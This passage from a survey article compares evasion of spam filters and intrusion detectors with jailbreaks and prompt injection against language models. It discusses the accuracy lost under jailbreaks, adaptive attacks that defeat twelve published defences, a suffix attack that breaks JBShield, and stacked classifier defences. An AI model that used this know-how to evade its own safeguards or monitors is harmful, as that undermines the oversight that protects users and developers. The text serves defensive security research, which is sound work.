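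Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making the models less capable. A poor reply from an ordinary chatbot could result from either its refusal training or reduced capability, so they put disguised harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and disguised exam questions to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse them. In both tests, the disguises that best overcame refusals elsewhere tended to worsen the answers most.

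*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses a phrase search as its main measure, alongside a language-model judge. A reply counts as a success if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not an error message.

Newer evidence suggests how much counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success can inflate a result. *JailMeter* (2026) collected 330 such replies from GPT-4o mini and accepted only those that answered the original question completely and clearly. Of these, 73 (22%) qualified. The standard is strict, since a partial answer may also help an attacker. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on the same replies. StrongREJECT ranked second, agreeing with the human labels 93% of the time. About a third of the successes reported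 by another widely used judge were failures.

A judge's mistakes matter more when the attacker can try many times, because an attack that continues until the judge counts a success will eventually produce a reply that the judge wrongly labels harmful. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examines an attack that tries thousands of variations of each request on a small model. From a hand-checked sample of 500 replies, it estimates that 14% of the successes counted by one judge were really harmful, compared with 79% for another.

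### Forbidden arithmetic

StrongREJECT rates whether an answer is convincing, not whether it is correct. Checking a weapon recipe takes an expert, and even an expert could not say how good the recipe would have been without the disguise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse questions with known answers.

The researchers made models refuse harmless questions in three ways. They instructed some models to refuse all questions about mathematics or biology, and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusals and reworded school arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. As a control, they also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, to separate the effect of an odd subject from the effect of the jailbreak. The models then refused most of the forbidden questions.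 A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused over 99% of mathematics questions when instructed to.

Nikolić and colleagues then attacked the models and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

The jailbroken accuracy covers only questions that the model answered, so refusals do not raise an attack's tax.

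Across eight attacks and five benchmarks, the tax, or relative loss of accuracy, ranged from nothing to 92%. The largest losses came from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers. On school arithmetic, PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by 91%, from 94% to about 8%. On the hardest competition problems, accuracy fell by more than 80% under PAIR and by more than 40% under two other attacks that rephrase or translate the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy, although PAIR and a related attack got past its refusals more than 99% of the time.

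Some attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy. Countermanding the instruction to refuse left accuracy unchanged, and retraining the model to answer again had little effect on it. These results show that the knowledge was still in the model, but an ordinary chatbot user can do neither. The attack available to such a user that largely preserved accuracy was filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, but in one test it worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Overall, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

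Souly and colleagues had found PAIR to be one of the most effective attacks, so the two studies seem to disagree about it, probably because they measured different things. An answer to an arithmetic problem can be detailed, confident and wrong, and StrongREJECT's formula doesn't measure correctness. An attack that rewrites a question can also lose a number needed for the answer. Nikolić and colleagues therefore tested a version of PAIR that was told to change only the text around the question.

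One of their examples shows how hard such errors are to notice. A jailbroken model worked through a problem about two smugglers' pay and concluded that one earned 7 kilograms more than the other, when the correct answer was 20. The reply showed all its reasoning, and the mistake was in one intermediate step.

### Stronger models lose less

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported a similar measurement on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4. They tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two disguises that had got past an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers. Both disguises split the request into pieces and made the model disguise its answer. Accuracy was 74.2% without a disguise, 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second.

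The loss is larger than it looks, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. The first disguise left the model only seven points above guessing, compared with 49 points normally. Cunningham and colleagues were still not reassured, because the gap between the two disguises suggested that attackers could probably find others that reduce the model's accuracy less.

Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best result, since a serious attacker would do the same.

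With a jailbreak, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy with one.

| Model | Biology knowledge (WMDP) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Gene-cloning problems (CloningScenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% |
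| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% → 77.8% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% → 82.4% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9% → 87.8% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

On the graduate science questions, the strongest model scored higher with disguise than Opus 4.5 did without it. A defender who counts on disguise to halve a model's accuracy therefore also has to consider how accurate the model was to begin with. The comparison with January is loose, because the 28 jailbreaks include many easy ones and the average hides a few that still substantially reduced every model's accuracy.

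Much of the improvement comes from decoding. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, models that decoded a cipher successfully were much more likely to answer correctly, and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Wei and colleagues had anticipated this, as had *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025). In the *Jailbreak-Tuning* tests, ciphers and rarely used languages often got a reply but seldom a useful one.

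This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found that the tax was about as large for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for smaller ones. But they tested no ciphers, only attacks that reworded or translated the question or added text to it. Being better at decoding hidden questions doesn't help a model recover a number that a rewrite has dropped. Zhu and colleagues compared models that differed in more than size, and they gave the strongest, Opus 4.6, far more time to think. Without that extra time, its score on the graduate science questions fell from 85.9% to 70.9%. They found the trend in one company's models, so it may not hold equally for others.

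### The older costs beside the new ones

Spam and intrusion researchers seldom measured how much disguise reduced the payload's value. Neither Lowd and Meek nor Wittel and Wu tested whether people still bought anything from a message with a hundred stray words at the bottom. Readers needed a moment to decipher "Vi@gra", and an unknown number of them presumably did not try. Wagner and Soto came closest to observing a loss, since their intruder had to settle for a secret administrator account instead of an interactive shell.

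The old and new results can still be compared by what each disguise does to the payload.

| Disguise | What happens to the payload | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Good words added to spam | Stays as it was | A longer, odder message; lost sales not measured |
| Harmless system calls added to an intrusion | Stays as it was | About 16 extra calls for each working call |
| Text added to a chatbot request by automated search | Stays as it was | About 2% of accuracy in the best recent case |
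| Misspelt spam | The recipient must decode it | Some readers' patience; not measured |
| Request in a cipher | The model must decode it | Little to severe, depending on the cipher and model |
| Intrusion with a new goal | Replaced by another | The shell, though the new account was about as useful |
| Request rewritten by another model | May change in the rewriting | Up to 91% of accuracy on school arithmetic |

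In every period, disguises that leave the payload unchanged tend to weaken the attack only slightly. The adversarial suffixes of Zou and colleagues barely reduced accuracy on any of the Claude models that Zhu and colleagues tested. The smallest loss in the table is for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text to put in front of a question. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this text misleads the classifier while the model ignores it and answers the question. If so, it serves the same purpose as the good words in a spam message.

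Across the 28 jailbreaks, however, the model generally lost more accuracy when the disguise added more text, and this was also true among the jailbreaks without ciphers. By contrast, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that the one jailbreak prompt it tested slightly improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on harmless tasks.

### Whether the cost protects the defender

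An average over many jailbreaks is a poor measure of how much protection a defender gets, because an attacker can pick the easiest disguise that works, like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model. Souly and colleagues found that most of their 37 jailbreaks scored poorly, but that choosing the best one for each question gave an average score of at least 0.95 on all three models they tested.

A filter can help by blocking the disguises that do little damage to the model's answers, leaving only those that do a lot. Zhu and colleagues found some evidence of this. Most of their jailbreaks failed against Anthropic's current classifiers, and the complex ciphers that often got through reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking got through more often and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Among 135 versions from one search, those that evaded the classifier better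 did no more damage to the answers. Lowd and Meek's spammer had a similar advantage, since testing words against the filter also meant that fewer had to be added to the spam.

Well-known disguises can also make an attack less likely to succeed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven published kinds of attack on eight openly available models. Overall, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% for disguised ones, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when the requests were disguised. Those models may have failed to understand the requests or recognised the disguise, though Maple and colleagues could not rule out errors by their automated judges.

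The effect of lost accuracy depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants one fact loses little. On the biology knowledge questions, the strongest Claude model's accuracy fell only from 89.9% to 87.8%. Small losses matter more in a long project. Suppose a plan needs ten correct answers, the model is as accurate on each as it is on graduate science questions, and the attacker cannot check any of them. If the errors are independent, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking would get all ten right 45% of the time without a disguise ($0.924^{10}$) and 26% of the time with an average one ($0.873^{10}$). For Opus 4 under the milder of the two January disguises, the chance would fall from 5% to less than 0.1%. A real attacker could do better by checking some steps or asking again.

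Zhu and colleagues found a larger loss in performance when a model had to do a long task on its own, searching the web and delegating work to copies of itself. Nine disguises reduced its score on biology tasks by 40% on average. At first the model decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could have read. The researchers had to push it to keep using the cipher, and even then it often stopped. An intruder evading a system-call detector also has to keep up the disguise until the end of the attack. Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary and expect that a skilled attacker could adapt the disguises to reduce the loss.

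Attackers may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. A spammer can count sales and an intruder can try the new account, but someone with a fluent, wrong set of laboratory instructions may learn of the error only when the work fails. This gives the defender some protection that older filters lacked. The protection is weaker against a careful attacker, who can test each disguise on harmless questions with known answers, as the researchers did, and keep the one that reduces accuracy the least. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on lost accuracy to argue that a model is safe to release unless they have measured the loss for that model, jailbreak and task.

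## Experiments on redesigned detectors

Disguising an attack does not always stop it from working, so developers also try to make filters harder to fool. The most direct method is to retrain a filter on disguised inputs that it missed.

### Retraining on known attacks

Lowd and Meek considered several defences against good-word attacks and found only frequent retraining effective. To test retraining, they split 10,000 messages in half. They padded the spam in the first half with good words that their simulated spammer had found, then added all 5,000 messages to the filters' training data. They tried including up to 100 copies of each message, because single copies would have little effect among the 500,000 original messages. They then padded the spam in the second half and tested the filters on that half.

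The table compares the amount of spam each filter blocked under attack with the amount the original filter blocked when nobody was attacking it.

| Filter | Good words the spammer used | Original filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First ones found | 63% less | No real change |
| Naive Bayes | Strongest ones found | 87% less | 1.4% more |
| Maximum entropy | First ones found | 99.8% less | 0.3% more |
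| Maximum entropy | Strongest ones found | 99.9% less | 0.15% less |

Retraining works because a good word that has appeared in enough padded spam no longer counts as a sign of legitimate mail. The retrained filters also blocked slightly more unpadded spam than the original filters did.

But the padding in both halves came from the same word lists. Lowd and Meek did not let the spammer search for new words against the retrained filters, so the test measured how well the filters recognised a known attack. They also chose the number of copies using results on the test data, which probably overstates the retrained filters' performance a little. They acknowledged that they were assuming, and hoping, that a filter's owner could retrain it faster than spammers could find new words. In their own experiment, the spammer needed only a few thousand test messages to find a new list.

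Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) found the same benefit in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*. They divided 36,674 messages into batches by date, trained filters on each batch and tested them on the next. When half of the test spam had 500 good words added, a standard filter's detection rate was 32% higher if half of its training spam had contained ten words from the same list. With 30 or more words in the training spam, padding made a message easier to catch. They warned that this training works only if spammers keep using the words the filter was trained on.

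In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 chatbot model. They compared the jailbreaks that worked with those that failed using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) so that its internal activity during a successful jailbreak became more like its average activity during a failed one.

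On 1,988 prompts held out of training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. The model refused 3.0% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, down from 3.5%, so it was not simply refusing everything. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. About 90% of the jailbreaks that had worked before the fine-tuning now failed. The rest account for only about 4.4 percentage points of the 7% success rate, so a few prompts that had failed before the fine-tuning apparently worked after it.

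Because these prompts were held out from training, the test was somewhat harder than the 2005 test, in which the same words reappeared. But they came from the same collection as the training prompts, and Suresh and colleagues did not report an attack designed against the fine-tuned model. The result shows that the fine-tuning generalised to similar jailbreaks.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compares 19 attacks and gives some idea of what happens when attackers change methods. Luo and Han tried three famous role-play prompts, including "Do Anything Now", on 100 harmful requests. On the older model Vicuna, each prompt worked for at least 95 of the requests within five attempts. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, none worked for more than one request, although the same requests without any disguise succeeded 7 times on GPT-4o and 5 times on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han think safety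 training against these fixed personas is the likely reason. The prompts had come to reduce the attacker's chances of success, as random dictionary words had for spammers by 2004. Yet a different method, which hides the request inside other structured text, still worked for 98 of the requests to GPT-4o and 60 of those to Claude Sonnet 4, with up to 36 attempts each.

### Judging the parts of a message separately

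Instead of learning each new list of good words, a filter can be designed so that good words count for less. Jorgensen and colleagues did this with multiple-instance learning, in which the filter divides a message into parts and treats the whole message as spam if any part looks like spam. If part $j$ has the score $s_j$, with higher scores meaning more spam-like, the filter calculates

$$P(\text{legitimate}) = \prod_{j} \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_j}}$$

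Suppose an advertisement scores 3 and the spammer adds padding that scores −5. A filter that adds the scores gets −2, which gives a chance of spam of about 12%. The multiple-instance filter instead multiplies the chance that the advertisement is legitimate, 0.047, by the chance that the padding is legitimate, 0.993, so the chance of spam stays at about 95%. More padding cannot lower it, because no factor in the product can exceed 1.

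The method depends on separating the advertisement and the padding into different parts. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of dividing a message. The simplest was to cut it in half, since spammers usually put the padding at the beginning or end. The most successful was to sort the words into three groups, based on whether they were typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neutral in the training data.

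The table gives the share of spam that each filter caught. For the first two columns, the researchers set each filter so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam. In the last column, the spammer knew exactly which words the filter used and added every good word to every spam message.

| Filter | No padding | 500 good words in half of the spam | Padding chosen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
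| Logistic regression on the whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% | 5.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% | 41.6% |
| Words sorted into groups | 96.3% | 92.7% | 74.3% |

The filter that sorted words into groups performed well against a spammer who had to guess. When the spammer had full knowledge, the filter still caught 74% of the spam, but 23% of the messages it flagged were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter defeated for practical purposes in this case, though they added that no real spammer would know so much.

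The defense of cutting messages in half was easier to defeat. When the researchers scattered good words through the advertisement, the filter's detection rate fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. Adding a long enough block of good words at the end also worked, because the block extended into both halves.

Another of their tests shows why filters do not simply ignore innocent words. A version that used only the spam-like words was immune to padding, but it never caught more than 75.7% of the spam. Innocent words help a filter recognise real mail, but an attacker can exploit any evidence of innocence that is easy to fake. The experiment did not account for misspelt words. A spammer could misspell the suspicious words and so empty the group of spam-like words that the best version relied on.

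A filter can also seem robust because it never reads the padding. Jorgensen and colleagues tested a compression-based filter that, by default, read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message. The attack at first seemed to affect it relatively little. The good words were at the end of each message, so many of them probably fell past the limit. When the filter read 10,000 bytes, it caught only 62.7% of the spam. A reading limit may also explain why Tang and Li's language models missed padded spam.

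### Checking what system calls do

Mimicry attacks succeeded partly because intrusion detectors ignored the arguments of system calls, such as the name of the file to open. *Anomalous System Call Detection*, by Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, describes a detector that ignores the order of calls and judges each call by its arguments. It checks the length, character mix and structure of text, and whether a value belongs to a small set of usual ones.

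The length check works as follows. During training, the detector calculates the average length $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of each text argument. For an argument of length $l$ above the average, it then uses the bound

$$p(l) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(l - \mu)^2}$$

If file names average 20 characters with a standard deviation of 5, a 30-character name gets a value of 0.25 and a 220-character name gets about 0.0006. Low values count as suspicious, so padding an argument makes it look worse, whereas padding helps a spam message look legitimate.

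The detector built by Mutz and colleagues combines the results of the four checks. It gives the check on the mix of characters less weight when an argument is short, because those statistics are unreliable for short text. With the detector set to catch every attack, this weighting produced half as many false alarms as simply adding up the scores.

The researchers tested the detector on recordings from a 1999 evaluation by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It caught all 25 attacks that exploited flaws in four programs, and raised 39 false alarms. A detector that recorded sequences of calls missed three of the attacks and raised 208 false alarms. Checking more informative features reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. The result is strongest for buffer overflow attacks, since all 25 attacks were of this type and the researchers had chosen their checks after studying known attacks.

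Mutz and colleagues also ran the attack script that Wagner and Soto had disguised. The detector flagged 86 system calls, 84 of them for binary data in the arguments of a call to start a program. Mutz's team argued that the disguise would not have helped because the detector evaluates each call separately, so adding calls around it makes no difference.

This counters the padding, but Wagner and Soto had also changed the payload. Their final version opened no shell, so it may have avoided most of the calls that the detector flagged. However, Inoue and Somayaji report that a detector of this kind caught this version. Mutz and colleagues conceded that an intruder might imitate normal arguments as well as normal sequences.

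Other researchers gave the detector access to the program's memory. When a program makes a system call, its memory contains a list of return addresses, which show what part of the program made the call and how the program reached that point. Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, showed that an intruder can fake these addresses, though with difficulty. Earlier work had largely assumed that this was impossible.

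Checking the addresses still helped, because including all the false addresses made the intruder's code much longer. Many security flaws leave room for only a small amount of code, so an attack that works in principle may not fit. Gao and colleagues set aside the usual problem of false alarms by assuming that the detector had already learned all of the program's normal behaviour.

### Spotting odd text

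Padding often looks strange, so a simpler defence would be for the spam filter to look for lists of unrelated words. Lowd and Meek considered this in 2005 and expected it to fail, because a spammer could easily turn the list into plausible text. The spammer could search the internet for paragraphs that contained many good words, or use a language model to write sentences around them.

The same contest took place over chatbots after 2023. Early adversarial suffixes were gibberish, and developers tried to catch them with perplexity filters, which use a language model to measure how improbable a text is. For a text of $n$ words or pieces of words, the perplexity is

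$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A text's perplexity is 20 if the model gives each word a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if each word's probability is 1 in 5,000. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Perplexity is an average, so adding ordinary text to gibberish lowers it. If a language model gives each gibberish word a probability of 1 in 5,000 and each ordinary word 1 in 20, a text with 20 gibberish words after 100 ordinary ones has a perplexity of about 50. With 1,000 ordinary words, the perplexity falls to about 22. A filter could avoid this by measuring short stretches separately, much as a multiple-instance spam filter judges the parts of a message.

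Fluent jailbreaks are a more serious problem. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, note that attackers can get round perplexity filters by writing prompts that read naturally, as Lowd and Meek had expected spammers to do. Persona framing was always fluent, so such a filter has little to detect. Luo and Han found that a perplexity filter reduced the success of five attacks on two older models by 19.2% on average, about as much as if it had stopped one attack completely and none of the others. The filter also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 8.9%. PromptGuard, a small trained detector, reduced attack success by 54.0% and lowered quality by only 0.8%.

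A prompt that reads naturally may still cause unusual activity inside the model. Suresh and colleagues took the 100 internal features most strongly associated with successful jailbreaks and found that successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of them on average, compared with 5.3 for failed ones. Some difference was inevitable because they had chosen the features for that association, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall. If attackers cannot control this activity as easily as they control the wording, a detector may work better if it looks for unusual activity instead of unusual wording.

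### Noise and secrecy

Lowd and Meek rejected the idea of making a spam filter's verdicts unreliable to hinder spammers who test messages against it. If the filter gives the wrong verdict with a fixed probability, the spammer can send each test message several times and go by the majority.

If the filter reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, the spammer can still usually find the true verdict by repeating each test. The majority of five tests is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 15 about 0.4%. At 15 tests each, the 3,083 test messages of the quick attack on naive Bayes would become about 46,000. The noise therefore makes the attack much more work, but it also makes the filter misjudge a fifth of everyone else's mail. Adding noise only to borderline messages causes fewer errors, but the spammer can then identify messages close to the boundary by their inconsistent verdicts.

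Chatbots are unintentionally noisy because they normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request can be refused once and answered the next time. This helps a persistent attacker even more than noise in a spam filter would, since the attacker needs only one useful answer and doesn't have to average repeated results. Luo and Han sent 100 undisguised harmful requests and counted how many succeeded at least once.

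| Model | Up to 5 attempts | Up to 36 attempts | Up to 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 94 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 63 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Repeating the requests was almost enough to defeat the weakest model but helped little against the two stronger ones, which refused most requests on every attempt. Some of the later successes may also be mistakes by the automated judge.

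A defender can also keep part of the design secret. Wagner and Soto assumed that the intruder knew everything in the detector's records, in line with the 19th-century principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Some recent defences still depend on a secret, including two prompt-injection defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

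The first, Data Sentinel, gives a separate model a secret key and instructs it to repeat the key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably interfered, and the defence flags it. Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks in its original tests. Nasr and colleagues then trained a language model to write attacks by trial and error, and these attacks got past the defence in every case. The system under attack also did the attacker's task about as well as an undefended one would have.

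The second defence, MELON, runs an AI agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless substitute. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the material it was reading. An automated search that was given no information about the second run still succeeded 76% of the time, by finding attacks that worked only in the run with the real request. Given full details of the design, it succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret therefore reduced the success rate, but by much too little to protect the system.

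### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked these two defences and ten other published ones. The original papers on most of the 12 had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team argued that those tests had been too easy, because developers had usually tried a fixed collection of old attacks or run a standard automated attack without adjusting it to the defence.

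The researchers used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Their automated attacks generated texts, scored how well each one worked, and used the best to generate better ones. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
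|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secrets | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign, a defense based on training, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered pictures gave little protection against new alterations. The classifiers became robust only when training included fresh attacks generated throughout the process, and then only against the kinds of attack used. Neither Lowd and Meek nor Suresh and colleagues retrained their systems this way, so their low failure rates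 are weak evidence of how those systems would perform against an attacker who responds to the retraining.

The separate detectors failed partly because many of the successful texts looked harmless. For example, a text can read like an ordinary office rule and still redirect an AI agent. Nasr and colleagues report that a detector could not flag such texts without blocking many more harmless ones. The attacker in these tests could see the detector's confidence score, as Hosseini and colleagues could when they tested Perspective. Hiding the score would make it harder to search for texts that evade the detector, but people broke these detectors as well.

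The people were contestants in a public competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 took part, and together they beat all 40 challenges. The automated search attempted a selection of these challenges and succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because a challenge counted as beaten if any one of them succeeded. It still reflects the situation of a public chatbot, since many people can attack it and anyone who succeeds can publish the method.

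Only two of the study's 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten were tested against prompt injection. The best attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. In the injection tests with AI agents, software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, so a success meant that the payload had survived. In the jailbreak tests, the researchers checked the successes by hand for errors in the automated scoring, but they did not measure how accurate the harmful answers were.

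Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Inoue and Somayaji defended intrusion detectors on the same grounds in 2006.

### A detector broken and rebuilt

JBShield, a defence that examines a model's internal activity while the model reads a prompt, shows how a redesign can fail and what a better one might look like. It separately scores how closely the activity resembles that caused by harmful requests and that caused by known jailbreaks, and it flags the prompt only if both scores are high. Its designers had reported a 0% success rate for attacks on one Llama model, including an attack adapted to the defence.

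The rule that both scores must be high is a weakness. If $A_1$ is the set of prompts with a low harm score and $A_2$ the set with a low jailbreak score, JBShield accepts every prompt in either set:

$$A = A_1 \cup A_2$$

An attacker therefore has to lower only one score. Derya and Sunar adapted the automated suffix search of Zou and colleagues so that it reduced the model's tendency to refuse and lowered JBShield's harm score at the same time. The jailbreak score remained high in every successful attack.

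The attack's success rate averaged 46.2% over five settings and reached 53.4% in the best one. These percentages exclude requests for which the search found no suffix. In the best setting, the search found one for 88 of 100 requests, so the attack worked on 47 of the 100. A simpler version that targeted only the harm score also worked on 47. When the researchers rebuilt JBShield with different numbers of training examples, the success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so the weakness did not come from one unlucky choice of data.

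JBShield's designers had tested it against an adaptive attacker and reported a 0% attack success rate. They did not describe the attack in detail, so Derya and Sunar could not find out why it had failed. The result of an adaptive test depends on how good the attack is, so calling a test adaptive is not enough to show that a defense is robust.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that examines more of the model's activity. Earlier research had found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. The new detector measures how closely the model's activity matches this pattern at three depths in the model and at the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It then compares these numbers, written as a vector $f$, with the average $\mu$ for a group of ordinary prompts:

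$$d = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together, so an unusual difference counts for more. The detector calculates a prompt's distance from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of plainly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. It needs no jailbreak examples for training.

The new detector, with a threshold meant to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, caught all 164 prompts that the researchers had built to defeat JBShield. They then designed two more attacks with full knowledge of the new detector. The better one succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps. The attacker's two aims conflicted because the changes that stopped the model from refusing also moved the 15 numbers away from their normal values.

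This is better evidence than most defences have, but the low figure applies to one kind of attack on one small model. The new detector caught only 58% of PAIR's rewritten requests, while JBShield caught 77%. A sensible attacker would therefore switch from suffixes to fluent prompts. The 5% false-alarm rate is also far above the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for Claude's filters. With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, the new detector caught 81% of the prompts built to defeat JBShield.

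### Combining defences

If every detector has gaps, several together may cover more. Mutz and colleagues suggested running their detector alongside one that checks the order of system calls, so that an intruder would have to imitate both normal arguments and normal sequences. This is the opposite of JBShield's rule. If an alarm from either detector is enough, an input has to get past both:

$$A = A_1 \cap A_2$$

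Requiring inputs to pass both detectors can only shrink the set of accepted inputs, which is bad for the attacker. But harmless inputs must also pass both, so false alarms accumulate.

Luo and Han tested such combinations on chatbots. They considered 15 defences of three types: detectors that check the request, changes to the prompt's wording, and detectors that check the answer together with the request. They first discarded combinations that made ordinary answers much worse, then tested the rest against five attacks on the older models Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

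The best single detector reduced attack success by 79.9%. The combination recommended for the highest security used two detectors on the request, a reminder added to the prompt and three detectors on the answer. It reduced attack success by 97.4%, but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 9.2% and added about two seconds to each reply. A combination of two detectors reduced attack success by 86.7% without slowing replies.

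Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If the two detectors in the smaller combination had failed independently, their separate reductions of 54.0% and 79.9% would have given a joint reduction of about 91% ($1 - 0.460 \times 0.201$). The measured reduction was 86.7%, so they probably tend to miss some of the same attacks. The gap was larger for a pair that checked answers, which achieved 83.7% against an expected 90%. These estimates are rough because the percentages are averages over several attacks and two models.

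The combinations also worked on two newer models. The largest combination reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also blocked about 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to look harmful, while the two-detector combination blocked 1.2%. The models had refused none of these prompts on their own. Ordinary users seldom write such prompts, so the share of harmless prompts blocked in everyday use would be lower.

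These figures are for attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Luo and Han chose their five attacks because these had succeeded on unprotected models, and they acknowledge that this may have left out attacks aimed at particular defences. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to several detectors at once and evaded those too, but they did not report how much harder each added detector made evasion.

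## Red-team trials of safeguards around current models

Companies and governments run red-team trials, in which people attack a whole system with its owner's permission, including the model's refusals, the guard classifiers and the software that connects them. In laboratory experiments, researchers usually choose the attacks and test them on one filter or one model. Red-team attackers are often paid. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

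Red teams often report how many hours, queries or dollars an attacker needed instead of a success rate. These figures are more useful because a determined attacker keeps going until something works.

### Written rules and invented examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic focused on stopping universal jailbreaks. They reasoned that an amateur who wants to build a weapon cannot check the answers a model gives and needs nearly all of them to be detailed and correct, so an attack that works on one question in ten would not help much.

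Their "constitution" is a written list of what the system should allow and block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests writes questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known kinds of jailbreak. They also have a model invent new attacks. The developers then train the classifiers on all these examples and on ordinary harmless requests.

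A spam filter that learns only from real mail cannot learn a new tactic until spammers use it. Anthropic's method lets a developer add a rule and generate examples before anyone attacks, but the examples cover only disguises that the developers think of or their models generate.

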